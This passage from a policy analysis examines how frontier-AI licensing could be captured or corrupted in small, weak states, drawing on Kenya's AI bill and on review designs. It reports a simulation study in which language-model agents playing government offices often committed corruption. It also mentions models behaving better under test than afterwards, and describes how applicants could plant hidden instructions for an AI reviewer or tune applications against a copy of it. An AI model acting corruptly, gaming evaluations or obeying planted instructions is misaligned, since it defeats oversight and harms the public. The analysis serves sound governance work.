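The bill didn't specify a staff size or budget. The Commissioner could hire whoever was "necessary" after consulting the public service and salaries commissions. Money would come from the National Assembly, grants and gifts, and any funds the office acquired through its work. The funding clause did not bar gifts from AI developers, so developers would have had an easy and legal way to capture the regulator.

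*The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (Latif, 2026), a legal analysis from the University of Nairobi, calls this funding entirely inadequate. The office would have had to assess risks across the whole economy, run the sandboxes, investigate complaints and teach the public about AI. Kenya's central bank, which does comparable technical supervision in one sector, has a yearly budget in the billions of shillings. Latif proposes guaranteeing the office a fixed percentage of the country's technology-sector revenue.

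The new office would also have overlapped with existing ones. A lender that scores borrowers by algorithm might answer to the central bank, the data protection commissioner and the AI Commissioner, and the bill had no procedure for settling conflicts between them. Each office could demand its own bribe, as in Shleifer and Vishny's model.

Latif's main objection is that the bill barely regulated the companies that make the underlying models. She gives the example of a Kenyan hospital whose diagnostic tool runs on a model trained in the United States and adjusted in Ireland. If the tool makes a mistake, the Kenyan company that deployed it is liable, while the foreign company that chose the training data has no obligations to Kenya. On a generous reading, a foreign firm that sells a chatbot to Kenyans under its own name might count as a provider, but inspectors could not use their power to enter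 premises against a company that has none in Kenya.

### Why the committee rejected it

The Senate's technology committee thought the bill's penalties too harsh and its rules too heavy for a young industry. It feared that fines, prison terms and continuing paperwork would drive local developers out of the market (Ngugi 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). Most of these developers are low-margin start-ups that adapt open-source tools for farming, health, lending or education. The fear seems justified, since a fine of five million shillings could close such a firm but would be negligible for a frontier developer. Ngugi also mentions fines based on turnover and a separate AI Authority, neither of which appears in the bill's text.

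The committee also wanted a national policy before a law (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). The cabinet had set up its own AI committee on 30 June (CIPIT, *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*), and the technology ministry consulted the public on a draft policy from 21 July to 4 August (Digital Policy Alert, *Ministry of Information, Communications and the Digital Economy opened consultation*). The draft includes plans to change existing laws. The lawyers Issaias and Khaoma take this as a sign that AI rules will be spread among those laws (2026, *Kenya's AI governance framework continues to take shape*).

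The committee's recommendation does not formally defeat the bill. In August, Mzalendo's parliamentary tracker, *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026), listed it at second reading with no recorded vote. The Senate has since adjourned until February 2027 (Tupikova, *Kenya Senate Defers Motion to Annul Six Gambling Regulations*, 2026), so a vote before then is unlikely.

Another objection is that officials might use such powers against their critics. Orembo (2026) points out in *What Kenya's AI Bill Gets Wrong About Political Expression* that the bill set the same maximum penalty for harmful deepfakes as for a banned surveillance system, with no exception for satire. Kenyan police had already arrested people over AI-generated images of the president's funeral. In May 2025 they arrested the software developer Rose Njeri, who had built a tool for emailing objections to a finance bill. A government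 that treats building such a tool as a crime could also block it by refusing a release licence, even if no official took a bribe.

### Copying the form of a regulator

The development researchers Lant Pritchett, Michael Woolcock and Matt Andrews use the term "isomorphic mimicry" for copying the form of a strong institution without its function. Their paper *Looking Like a State* (2013) compares this to a harmless animal that survives by looking dangerous. A weak agency needs money and approval from donors, ministers or foreign governments, who can easily see whether it has a modern statute and an organisation chart, but not whether its inspectors do their jobs. Copying the visible parts is therefore an easy way to win support, while an official who tries to make the agency work takes risks for little reward. The researchers also warn against giving a new institution its full workload before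 it can handle it.

allAfrica's *AI Regulation in Africa* (2026), an essay by the legal scholars Kinfe Yilma and Grace Mutung'u, makes a similar case against copying the European Union's AI Act. They want African countries to have AI laws, but not out of a "compulsion to signal regulatory modernity". Many African governments passed data protection laws on European lines and then never set up the supervising body, or set one up without the resources to enforce anything. The European model assumes well-funded regulators and citizens who know their rights.

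Parts of the Kenyan bill fit the description of mimicry well. The Standard's *Karen Nyamu sponsors Bill to regulate use of AI* reports that the bill was meant to align Kenya with international standards, including the European Act. It adopted the European risk levels but, as Orembo notes, did not match the penalties to them. It also left out the European duties on makers of general-purpose models, the part most relevant to frontier AI. Some of the text seems to have been copied from Kenyan law. A clause on reserve funds mentions "the Data Commissioner", probably a leftover from Kenya's data protection law. The penalties also apply to offences under section 34, although the offences are in section 35.

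But careless drafting doesn't prove that anyone wanted only the appearance of a regulator. Nyamu may have hoped that money and staff would follow. The theory also predicts that politicians will welcome an impressive statute that demands little of them, but the Senate committee rejected this one. The office never opened, so nobody can say how it would have worked.

The advice not to copy Europe is also too broad. A Kenyan law written from scratch would also need inspectors and money. Copying a good test is easier than inventing one, and African drug regulators gained a great deal by relying on the World Health Organization's assessments. It is better to judge a borrowed rule by how much work it gives the local office. Europe's risk levels would have made the Kenyan office responsible for AI in seven sectors from its first day. In Business Daily, Sharon Nzuki of the accounting firm EY suggests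 a more manageable order, starting with labelling, guidance and disclosure by public bodies, and adding punishment for high-risk systems once regulators have the means to assess them.

### The leverage of a small market

Even if Nairobi had a well-staffed licensing office, foreign developers might leave rather than apply. On 6 December 2026 Britain's business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, gave this risk as a reason not to legally require independent testing before release. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) reports his fear that Britain might pass such a law and find it had "lost access to the frontier models". British officials also worry that the country's AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator. Kenya is far more exposed to these risks than Britain.

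The risk depends on how much profit is at stake and how long the review takes. Suppose a model would earn its developer $4 million in a small country over the year before a newer one replaces it. A separate national review costs the developer $1.5 million and takes eight months. The remaining four months would bring in about $1.3 million, so the developer stays away. If the review took three months, the developer would earn $3 million, or $1.5 million after paying for the review, and would still apply unless officials demanded a bribe larger than that. Slow reviews or large bribes therefore drive developers out of small markets sooner than out of large ones.

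Reynolds was describing a hypothetical danger. Liam Byrne, an MP from the same party, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Developers sometimes give way to regulators. In 2023 OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy after an order from the data protection authority, and restored it about four weeks later with new privacy notices and age checks. But Italy was enforcing European Union law, and OpenAI could expect other member states to make similar demands. A developer might refuse the same demand from Kenya to discourage other countries from making it.

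Open-weight models make the problem worse because Kenyans can download them whether or not the developer has applied for a licence, and local start-ups already build on them. A licence requirement that drove away closed models would leave people with the open ones and deprive the country of the models that a developer can still correct or switch off after a mistake.

### Blocs, public purchasing and rules on use

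Small countries could bargain together. If ten countries like the one in the example accepted a single eight-month review, the developer would apply, because it would earn about $13 million in the remaining four months for the same $1.5 million cost. If each country kept its own review, each application would cost the developer more than it earned. The African Union has a continental AI strategy, but its medicines agency still leaves each approval to the member states. A bloc would gain real leverage only if its members gave up the power to approve AI individually.

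Latif argues that Kenya could also act alone by claiming authority over any foreign system that has effects there. Kenya did this in 2020 when it taxed digital services from companies with no office in the country. She would make foreign developers register and supply technical documents when Kenyan organisations use their models for high-risk purposes. The legal principle is sound, but the tax only required companies to pay a share of their revenue, while her proposal would need experts to check the documents. The proposed office had no guaranteed money to hire them, and a developer that disliked the requirements could still withdraw from Kenya.

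Governments have more control over what they buy. A health ministry can refuse to pay for a diagnostic system until the supplier shows that it works on Kenyan patients, and losing the contract hurts the supplier even if it has no office in Nairobi. Latif also wants public bodies to publish lists of the AI systems they use. This would help outsiders notice unusual purchases, which matters because officials can take bribes for contracts as easily as for permits.

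Rules on use reach further than rules on development, because the user is usually in the country even when the developer is not. A Kenyan bank has premises there and could lose its banking licence. The central bank could require it to test a credit-scoring system for unfair refusals, whether the underlying model is American, Chinese or a free download. The bank can't inspect how a foreign company trained its model, just as the hospital in Latif's example couldn't, but it can compare the system's decisions.

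None of this would stop someone from using a downloaded model to help design a biological weapon, because that person has no government contract or banking licence to lose. To guard against such dangers, an importing country depends on checks in the developer's home country. The American review of 2026 kept its standards secret and excluded open-weight models, so officials in Nairobi or Delhi could not have relied on it for the models they were least able to block.

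## Review designs proposed for AI, tested against the evidence

Most proposals for reviewing frontier AI come from the United States and Britain, where a government can hire engineers and a developer can take an official to court. They may fail in a country with few engineers and slow courts. The designs also differ in the powers a corrupt official could use to get bribes. Some let officials refuse a release, some only let them inspect the model, and others leave the judgement to private verifiers, insurers or AI systems.

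### An FDA for AI

The best-known proposal takes the American Food and Drug Administration (FDA) as its model. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes the core of the FDA's system as "approval regulation", in which a firm must run tests that the regulator can observe, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether the product may be sold. The regulator's power to refuse approval makes firms test more than they otherwise would. It also makes them behave well, because a drug company earns most from its newest products and will soon need another approval.

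Under a corrupt regulator, however, a developer that knows the same officials will decide on its next model has a reason to pay what they ask and not complain.

Drugs suit approval regulation unusually well. A regulator can identify the molecule, and the firms that develop new drugs are usually well known. Hospitals and insurers would notice a secret trial or an unapproved drug. Drugs also tend to fail in known ways, such as liver damage, and often enough for statisticians to estimate the risk.

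Carpenter and Ezell find that frontier AI fits most of these conditions badly. Customers can change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it or giving it new tools. An unapproved model can still cause harm if thieves steal it, whereas a drug that fails its trials stays out of use. Testers who try to provoke bad behaviour look mainly for dangers they have already imagined. Financial stress tests before the 2008 crisis had the same weakness, because they did not assume a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than afterwards.

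They consider the two greatest obstacles to be the difficulty of enforcing the rules on testing and release, and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk. In a weak state, the lack of indicators also leaves more decisions to officials' discretion, which gives them more opportunities to take bribes.

Even the FDA struggles to enforce its own conditions. Companies made 85 commitments to further study drugs it approved in 2008, and five years later they had fulfilled 26. American bank supervisors, another comparison Carpenter and Ezell use, employ more than 60,000 examiners.

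Carpenter and Ezell answer their own objections by arguing that a regulator can learn. American drug law began in 1906 with the power to inspect medicines and remove them from sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that a drug worked until 1962. A weak state could also start small, with registration and incident reports, and give officials a veto once they had a test to apply. But, as Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, the worst harm might come before the regulator has learned to prevent it.

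In a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI rules like those for aircraft, including the power to block or reverse a release. A bill analysis by California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) quotes his proposal that a qualified third party test large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. A small office could more plausibly cover that list than the seven sectors in Kenya's bill, because the list is much narrower.

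### Licensed private verifiers

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that governments set the goals of AI regulation and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, and the regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods. The design suits a state that can't pay engineers what AI companies pay them. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic.

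Competition is also the design's weakness, because a developer with a dangerous model will look for the most lenient regulator. To prevent this, the government would supervise the private regulators and revoke the licences of those that miss its goals. That could work for frequent, visible harms. But where the harm is a rare disaster, a lenient regulator would have as clean a record as a strict one for years, as Turkey's building inspectors did before the earthquakes. In a corrupt state, firms would also have reason to bribe officials for a licence to regulate.

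California has enacted a much weaker law along these lines. An early version of Senate Bill 813 would have let private bodies certify AI models and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits, according to LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813*. That would have made a false certificate very valuable. By June 2026 the bill would instead have created a state commission to write safety standards, with two of its seven seats for AI businesses. Amendments on 24 August removed the commission and the standards, and on 9 September the governor signed what was left.

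California's SB 813, as enacted, gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating "independent verification organizations", but developers do not have to hire one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*). Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that a companion law, AB 1405, requires a register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered auditors from conducting audits needed to comply with state law. CalMatters reports that auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it.

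The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, calls it the first such law in the nation, but LegiList records an April 2026 Virginia act under which a state agency licenses similar organisations. Illinois went further in July by requiring yearly independent audits of major frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). A yearly audit is still not a pre-deployment licence, because a developer can release several models between audits.

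SB 813 lets a verifier take its fee from the company it assesses, at market rates, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Gujarat's factories had much the same arrangement with their pollution auditors, and the auditors' reports were mostly false. If a developer pays a verifier $2 million a year and would normally keep it for five years, an unfavorable report in the first year could cost the verifier $8 million in later fees, even without a penalty in the contract. The law requires the agency to consider conflicts of interest, but it does not require anyone to assign verifiers or repeat their tests.

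The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade association, opposed the bill partly because verifiers need no minimum experience or accreditation. It also feared that voluntary audits would become expected in practice, because a court may treat an audit as relevant when someone sues over harm. The association has a commercial interest in fewer audits, but both points are fair. Its members include OpenAI, which supported both California bills.

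Anthropic's own proposal addresses the developer's influence differently. The developer would still hire the evaluator, but the evaluator would see the unredacted risk report, test the most capable models and publish its disagreements. It could also say whether the developer had redacted anything important. Publication would make a false report more likely to be caught, if someone else has enough access to check it.

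### Britain's powers of access

Britain's AI Security Institute can test models but has no legal power to make developers cooperate. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee early access to a model, or action when the institute disagrees with the developer. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's framework, including the lack of statutory access to models, independent checks on safety claims, evidence before release and power to halt deployment. The committee also wants stronger safeguards for irreversible releases.

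The power to inspect a model carries different risks of corruption from the power to block its release. An inspector who can only examine a model has no approval to sell, though he could sell the model's secrets or offer to leave a bad result out of his report for a bribe. Inspection alone would therefore be a sensible first power for a weak state, especially if the law also let the office bring in foreign testers. It would protect the public only if somebody could act on the findings.

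On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, named independent verification as one of four principles for AI and suggested that the experts might work inside the developers' laboratories. In the exchange, published in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) told him that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Developers would find it harder to withhold information from experts working inside their laboratories. But those experts would also socialise with the people they inspect, so Tirole's advice to keep such relationships short would matter more. Burnham's business secretary has rejected one part of the committee's case, a legal duty of independent testing before release.

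### Influence without bribes

Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about how AI companies influence the rules that govern them (*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, 2024). Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, where companies shape which problems policymakers work on. Thirteen mentioned advocacy such as lobbying, ten the influence of industry money on academics, and nine the control of information. Seven mentioned the companies' prestige, and seven their influence on the media. The counts reflect the concerns of a small group of experts, not how often each kind of influence occurs.

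A British case from September 2026 shows how close government and AI developers can be. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. Chi Onwurah, who chairs another Commons committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest" in a letter to the AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She did not accuse him of breaking any law. ARIA does not license AI, but a small country whose few AI experts move between the ministry, the licensing office and the developers would face the same problem more severely.

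Wei and colleagues propose remedies including more technical expertise in government, independent funding for research and stricter disclosure. A poor country can adopt disclosure fastest, for example by publishing records of officials' meetings with developers. It could also ban officials from working for a licence applicant for a year or two after they leave government. Some engineers would refuse a public job because of the ban, which is a problem where engineers are scarce.

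### Liability, bonds and insurance

A government could also let developers release AI without a licence and make them pay for the harm it causes, so officials would have no approvals to sell. But injured people would need a court that can decide a technical case against a rich foreign company, and weak states often lack one. Developers can also use contracts to shift the cost to others. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), another British parliamentary report, argues that AI developers have too much freedom to pass liability to the organisations that use their systems.

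Liability works worst for the largest harms. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and the developer could remove the danger for $20 million. The expected damage is $100 million, so the precaution is worth its cost. But if the developer has only $500 million, it can't lose more than that. Its expected loss is $5 million, or $1.25 million if the courts would hold it liable one time in four, so it will not spend the $20 million.

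A bond solves the problem of collecting the money because the developer deposits it in advance. The Surat emissions market used such deposits. A bond doesn't cover damage above the amount deposited, and an official who can declare it forfeit can threaten to do so to extort a bribe. A foreign bank or court could hold the money instead and release it only after a neutral ruling.

Compulsory insurance is more promising in principle. An insurer that covered the full $10 billion would charge at least $100 million, and far less if the developer removed the risk. That would give the developer a reason to spend the $20 million, and the insurer, with its own money at stake, would check that it had. The local official would only need to confirm that the policy was real and the insurer solvent, which is much easier than verifying a safety test.

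Such an insurer would be hard to find. Nobody has a claims history to estimate the 1% from, and one disaster could bankrupt the company that covered it. A real policy would probably cover far less than $10 billion, leaving the developer's incentive nearly as weak as before. Liability and insurance are therefore useful additions for ordinary harms, but they are a poor substitute for reviewing the dangers that most justify a licence.

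### AI systems as reviewers

A developer could not sway an AI reviewer with a bribe or the promise of a job. The reviewer could read a long safety report overnight and repeat a test a hundred times, which would help an office with only three engineers. Governments already use AI for some administrative work, and in 2025 Albania appointed an AI "minister" to fight corruption in public procurement.

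S P and Kumaraguru (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt*, used simulated governments to test the separate question of whether such systems would obey the rules of an office. Each AI agent played an institution, such as a treasury or a parliament, with its own powers and aims. Another program carried messages between the agents and updated the state of the simulated country, without suggesting corruption. The researchers used three simplified constitutions, labelled communist, socialist and federal, which differed in how much they concentrated power and in who oversaw it.

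Another language model then judged 28,112 segments of the transcripts. The researchers counted a run as corrupt if that model found at least one sufficiently serious and certain case of corruption, such as an abuse of authority or an exchange of favours. The table shows the share of corrupt runs.

| Model | "Communist" | "Socialist" | "Federal" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75% | 30% | 42% |
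| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 0% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 70% | 50% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5, 2 billion | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Qwen3.5, 4 billion | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.5, 9 billion | 100% | 80% | 100% |

S P and Kumaraguru conclude that a government's structure affected corruption more than the choice of model did, except where a model was corrupt in nearly every run. Simple safeguards helped in some settings but did not reliably prevent severe abuse. The broad pattern held when the researchers removed the political labels, though they tried this with only one model.

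The conclusion about structure is too strong for the evidence. GPT-5 mini did worst under the communist constitution and Claude under the federal one, so the effect of a structure depended on which model worked in it. The percentages also imply only about ten runs for most entries. With ten runs, an observed rate of 10% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 45%. Because one bad segment made a whole run count as a failure, longer runs had more chances to fail. The researchers checked the judge against people on 200 segments and found substantial agreement, but 200 segments are too few to measure a low rate of false alarms.

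A simulation like this can show that a kind of failure is possible, and an office could use one to find weak points before giving an AI system any authority. It can't be used to estimate the rate of corruption in a real licensing office. The agents dealt with one another rather than with a developer trying to win approval, and all the models are well behind the best of late 2026.

A real applicant could attack an AI reviewer in several ways. It could hide instructions to the reviewer in its safety report, or revise its application against a copy of the reviewer until the application passed. It could also pay whoever controls the reviewer's settings, as brokers in Toamasina seem to have paid people with access to the customs software. The licensing office would probably also have to rent its reviewer from a company whose models it licenses.

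AI reviewers would be safer as a check on people than as a substitute for them. The office could have two systems from different developers repeat the evaluators' tests and keep complete logs. An official would still sign the decision and explain why any result was overruled.

### When the deadline passes

Any of these reviews can run late, so the law must specify what happens when one does. If a missed deadline means automatic approval, a developer with an unsafe model gains by stalling. The developer can answer questions slowly, or submit ten versions of the model in a week to an office that can review only four in time. A corrupt official can help by not acting on the application. He never has to write a false report, so he has almost no chance of being caught.

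If an unanswered application counts as refused, officials can extort developers by not answering. A developer whose model would earn $50 million in a year loses about $137,000 for each day of delay. An official who can delay approval for 60 days without giving a reason can demand a bribe of up to $8 million.

Whether overdue applications should be approved or refused by default depends partly on how developers respond to the rule. Suppose 5% of overdue applications are for unsafe models, an unsafe release does $100 million of harm, and a safe one brings $20 million of benefit. Approving an overdue application then has an expected cost of $5 million, and refusing it has an expected cost of $19 million. If automatic approval raised the unsafe share to 30%, approval would cost $30 million and refusal $14 million.

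A better rule would transfer a late application from the office that delayed it to a second reviewer, such as a regional body, with its own short time limit. The first office would have to publish a list of its late files and refund the fee. It could pause the deadline only if the application lacked an item on a published checklist, so neither side could invent reasons to wait.

The country still needs a rule for what happens if the second reviewer is also late. It could allow a limited release through an API, which the office can reverse. Models above a published danger threshold should not have their weights released until they are reviewed. This leaves officials some room to extort developers by stalling, but it prevents a dangerous model from being released because nobody reviewed it in time.

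### One application in a small agency

Suppose a country sets up an AI office with 20 staff. Eight are engineers, four track incidents after release, three keep the register, two are lawyers and three handle money and administration. The office expects six frontier applications a year and has 60 days for each. A foreign developer applies to offer a model through an API.

The developer can see from the published rules whether its model needs a licence and what score the model must reach on the test for each danger. The model has to pass every test separately, and the test questions are secret. When the developer applies, a clerk enters the application in a public register, and the country's state auditor keeps a second list. The licensing office records the model's hash, but a foreign regulator stores the weights because a small new office would be an easy target for thieves.

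The full review has 12 tests. The foreign regulator has already run eight of them on the same version and shared the results, so the office accepts those results. The remaining four cover local languages and the tools the developer will offer in the country. A public draw picks three outside evaluators, some of them from abroad, who each run the four tests. A common fund pays them the same fee whatever they find. All three must report a pass, and the office's engineers then repeat every test.

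If an engineer needs 15 working days to repeat each test, the four tests take 60 days. Reading the foreign report and supervising the evaluators takes another 40. Eight engineers who each work 220 days a year could therefore handle 17 applications a year. Without reliance, they would have to repeat all 12 tests and could handle only eight. Either capacity is enough for six applications a year. But if six developers each updated their model every month and every update needed a new decision, the office would face 72 applications a year and would have to limit new reviews to a published list of important changes.

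Requiring three passes also exposes an honest developer to three possible extortionists. The repeat tests help with this risk too, because they are as likely to catch a false failure as a false pass. The office publishes its reasons, including the scores, the evaluators' code numbers, any disagreement between them and the foreign report it relied on. It withholds only the questions and details that would help an attacker.

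If the office refuses the licence, the developer can appeal to a panel that includes a foreign engineer. The panel orders a new run of the disputed test on the stored copy, so it doesn't have to choose between two experts' opinions. Speed matters as much as accuracy, because a 90-day appeal at $137,000 a day costs the developer about $12 million even if it is certain to win. An official could demand nearly that much to grant the licence without an appeal. A ten-day appeal lowers the sum to $1.4 million.

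### Whether a bribe still pays

The earlier condition for a corrupt deal compares the developer's gain with what both sides expect to lose. In the example given there, a false approval was worth $50 million, and one official with a post worth $120,000 had a 5% chance of exposure. The new agency has three evaluators, and the developer must bribe all of them. If each deal has an independent 5% chance of exposure, the chance that at least one is exposed is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%.

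The repeat tests raise the chance of detection further. If they expose a false report 53% of the time, the combined chance is about 60%. The table assumes that each evaluator also has $120,000 to lose.

| Arrangement | Chance of detection | Fine | Expected loss | Does the $50 million deal pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 5% | $10 million | $0.5 million | Yes |
| Three reviewers | 14% | $10 million | $1.5 million | Yes |
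| Three reviewers | 14% | $100 million | $14.3 million | Yes |
| Three reviewers and back-checks | 60% | $10 million | $6.2 million | Yes |
| Three reviewers and back-checks | 60% | $100 million | $60.2 million | No |
| The same, but the state collects the fine half the time | 60% | $100 million | $30.2 million | Yes |

Adding reviewers does little by itself, and neither back-checks nor a large fine is enough alone. Together they make the deal unprofitable, but only by $10 million. If the state collects the fine in fewer than 83% of the cases it detects, the deal becomes profitable again. A country whose courts take ten years to enforce a judgment against a foreign company will not reach that rate, so it would need the developer to deposit the money before the review.

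A $100 million deposit would be too large for a small market. At 5% interest, it would cost the developer $5 million a year, more than the $4 million that the model in the earlier example would earn in a small country. A false approval there is worth only $4 million, so a fine of about $6.3 million would be enough, and a deposit of that size would cost about $315,000 a year. If ten such countries relied on the same approval, a false one would be worth $40 million, and the fine would have to be about $66 million.

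The chance of detection depends much more on the honesty of the engineers who repeat the tests than on whether the three bribes would be exposed independently. If one investigation would reveal either all the bribes or none, three evaluators are no better than one, but the back-checks still bring it to about 55%. If the developer can also bribe the engineers who do the back-checks, it falls back to 14% or lower. Some of the repeat tests should therefore go to people outside the agency, preferably outside the country.

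The arithmetic also holds only if detection leads to a penalty. A minister who wants the developer's data centre in his district could ignore a failed back-check or return the deposit anyway. Having an outside party hold the deposit and publishing a record of the test would make this harder, but a 20-person agency cannot fine a company that the government has decided to protect.
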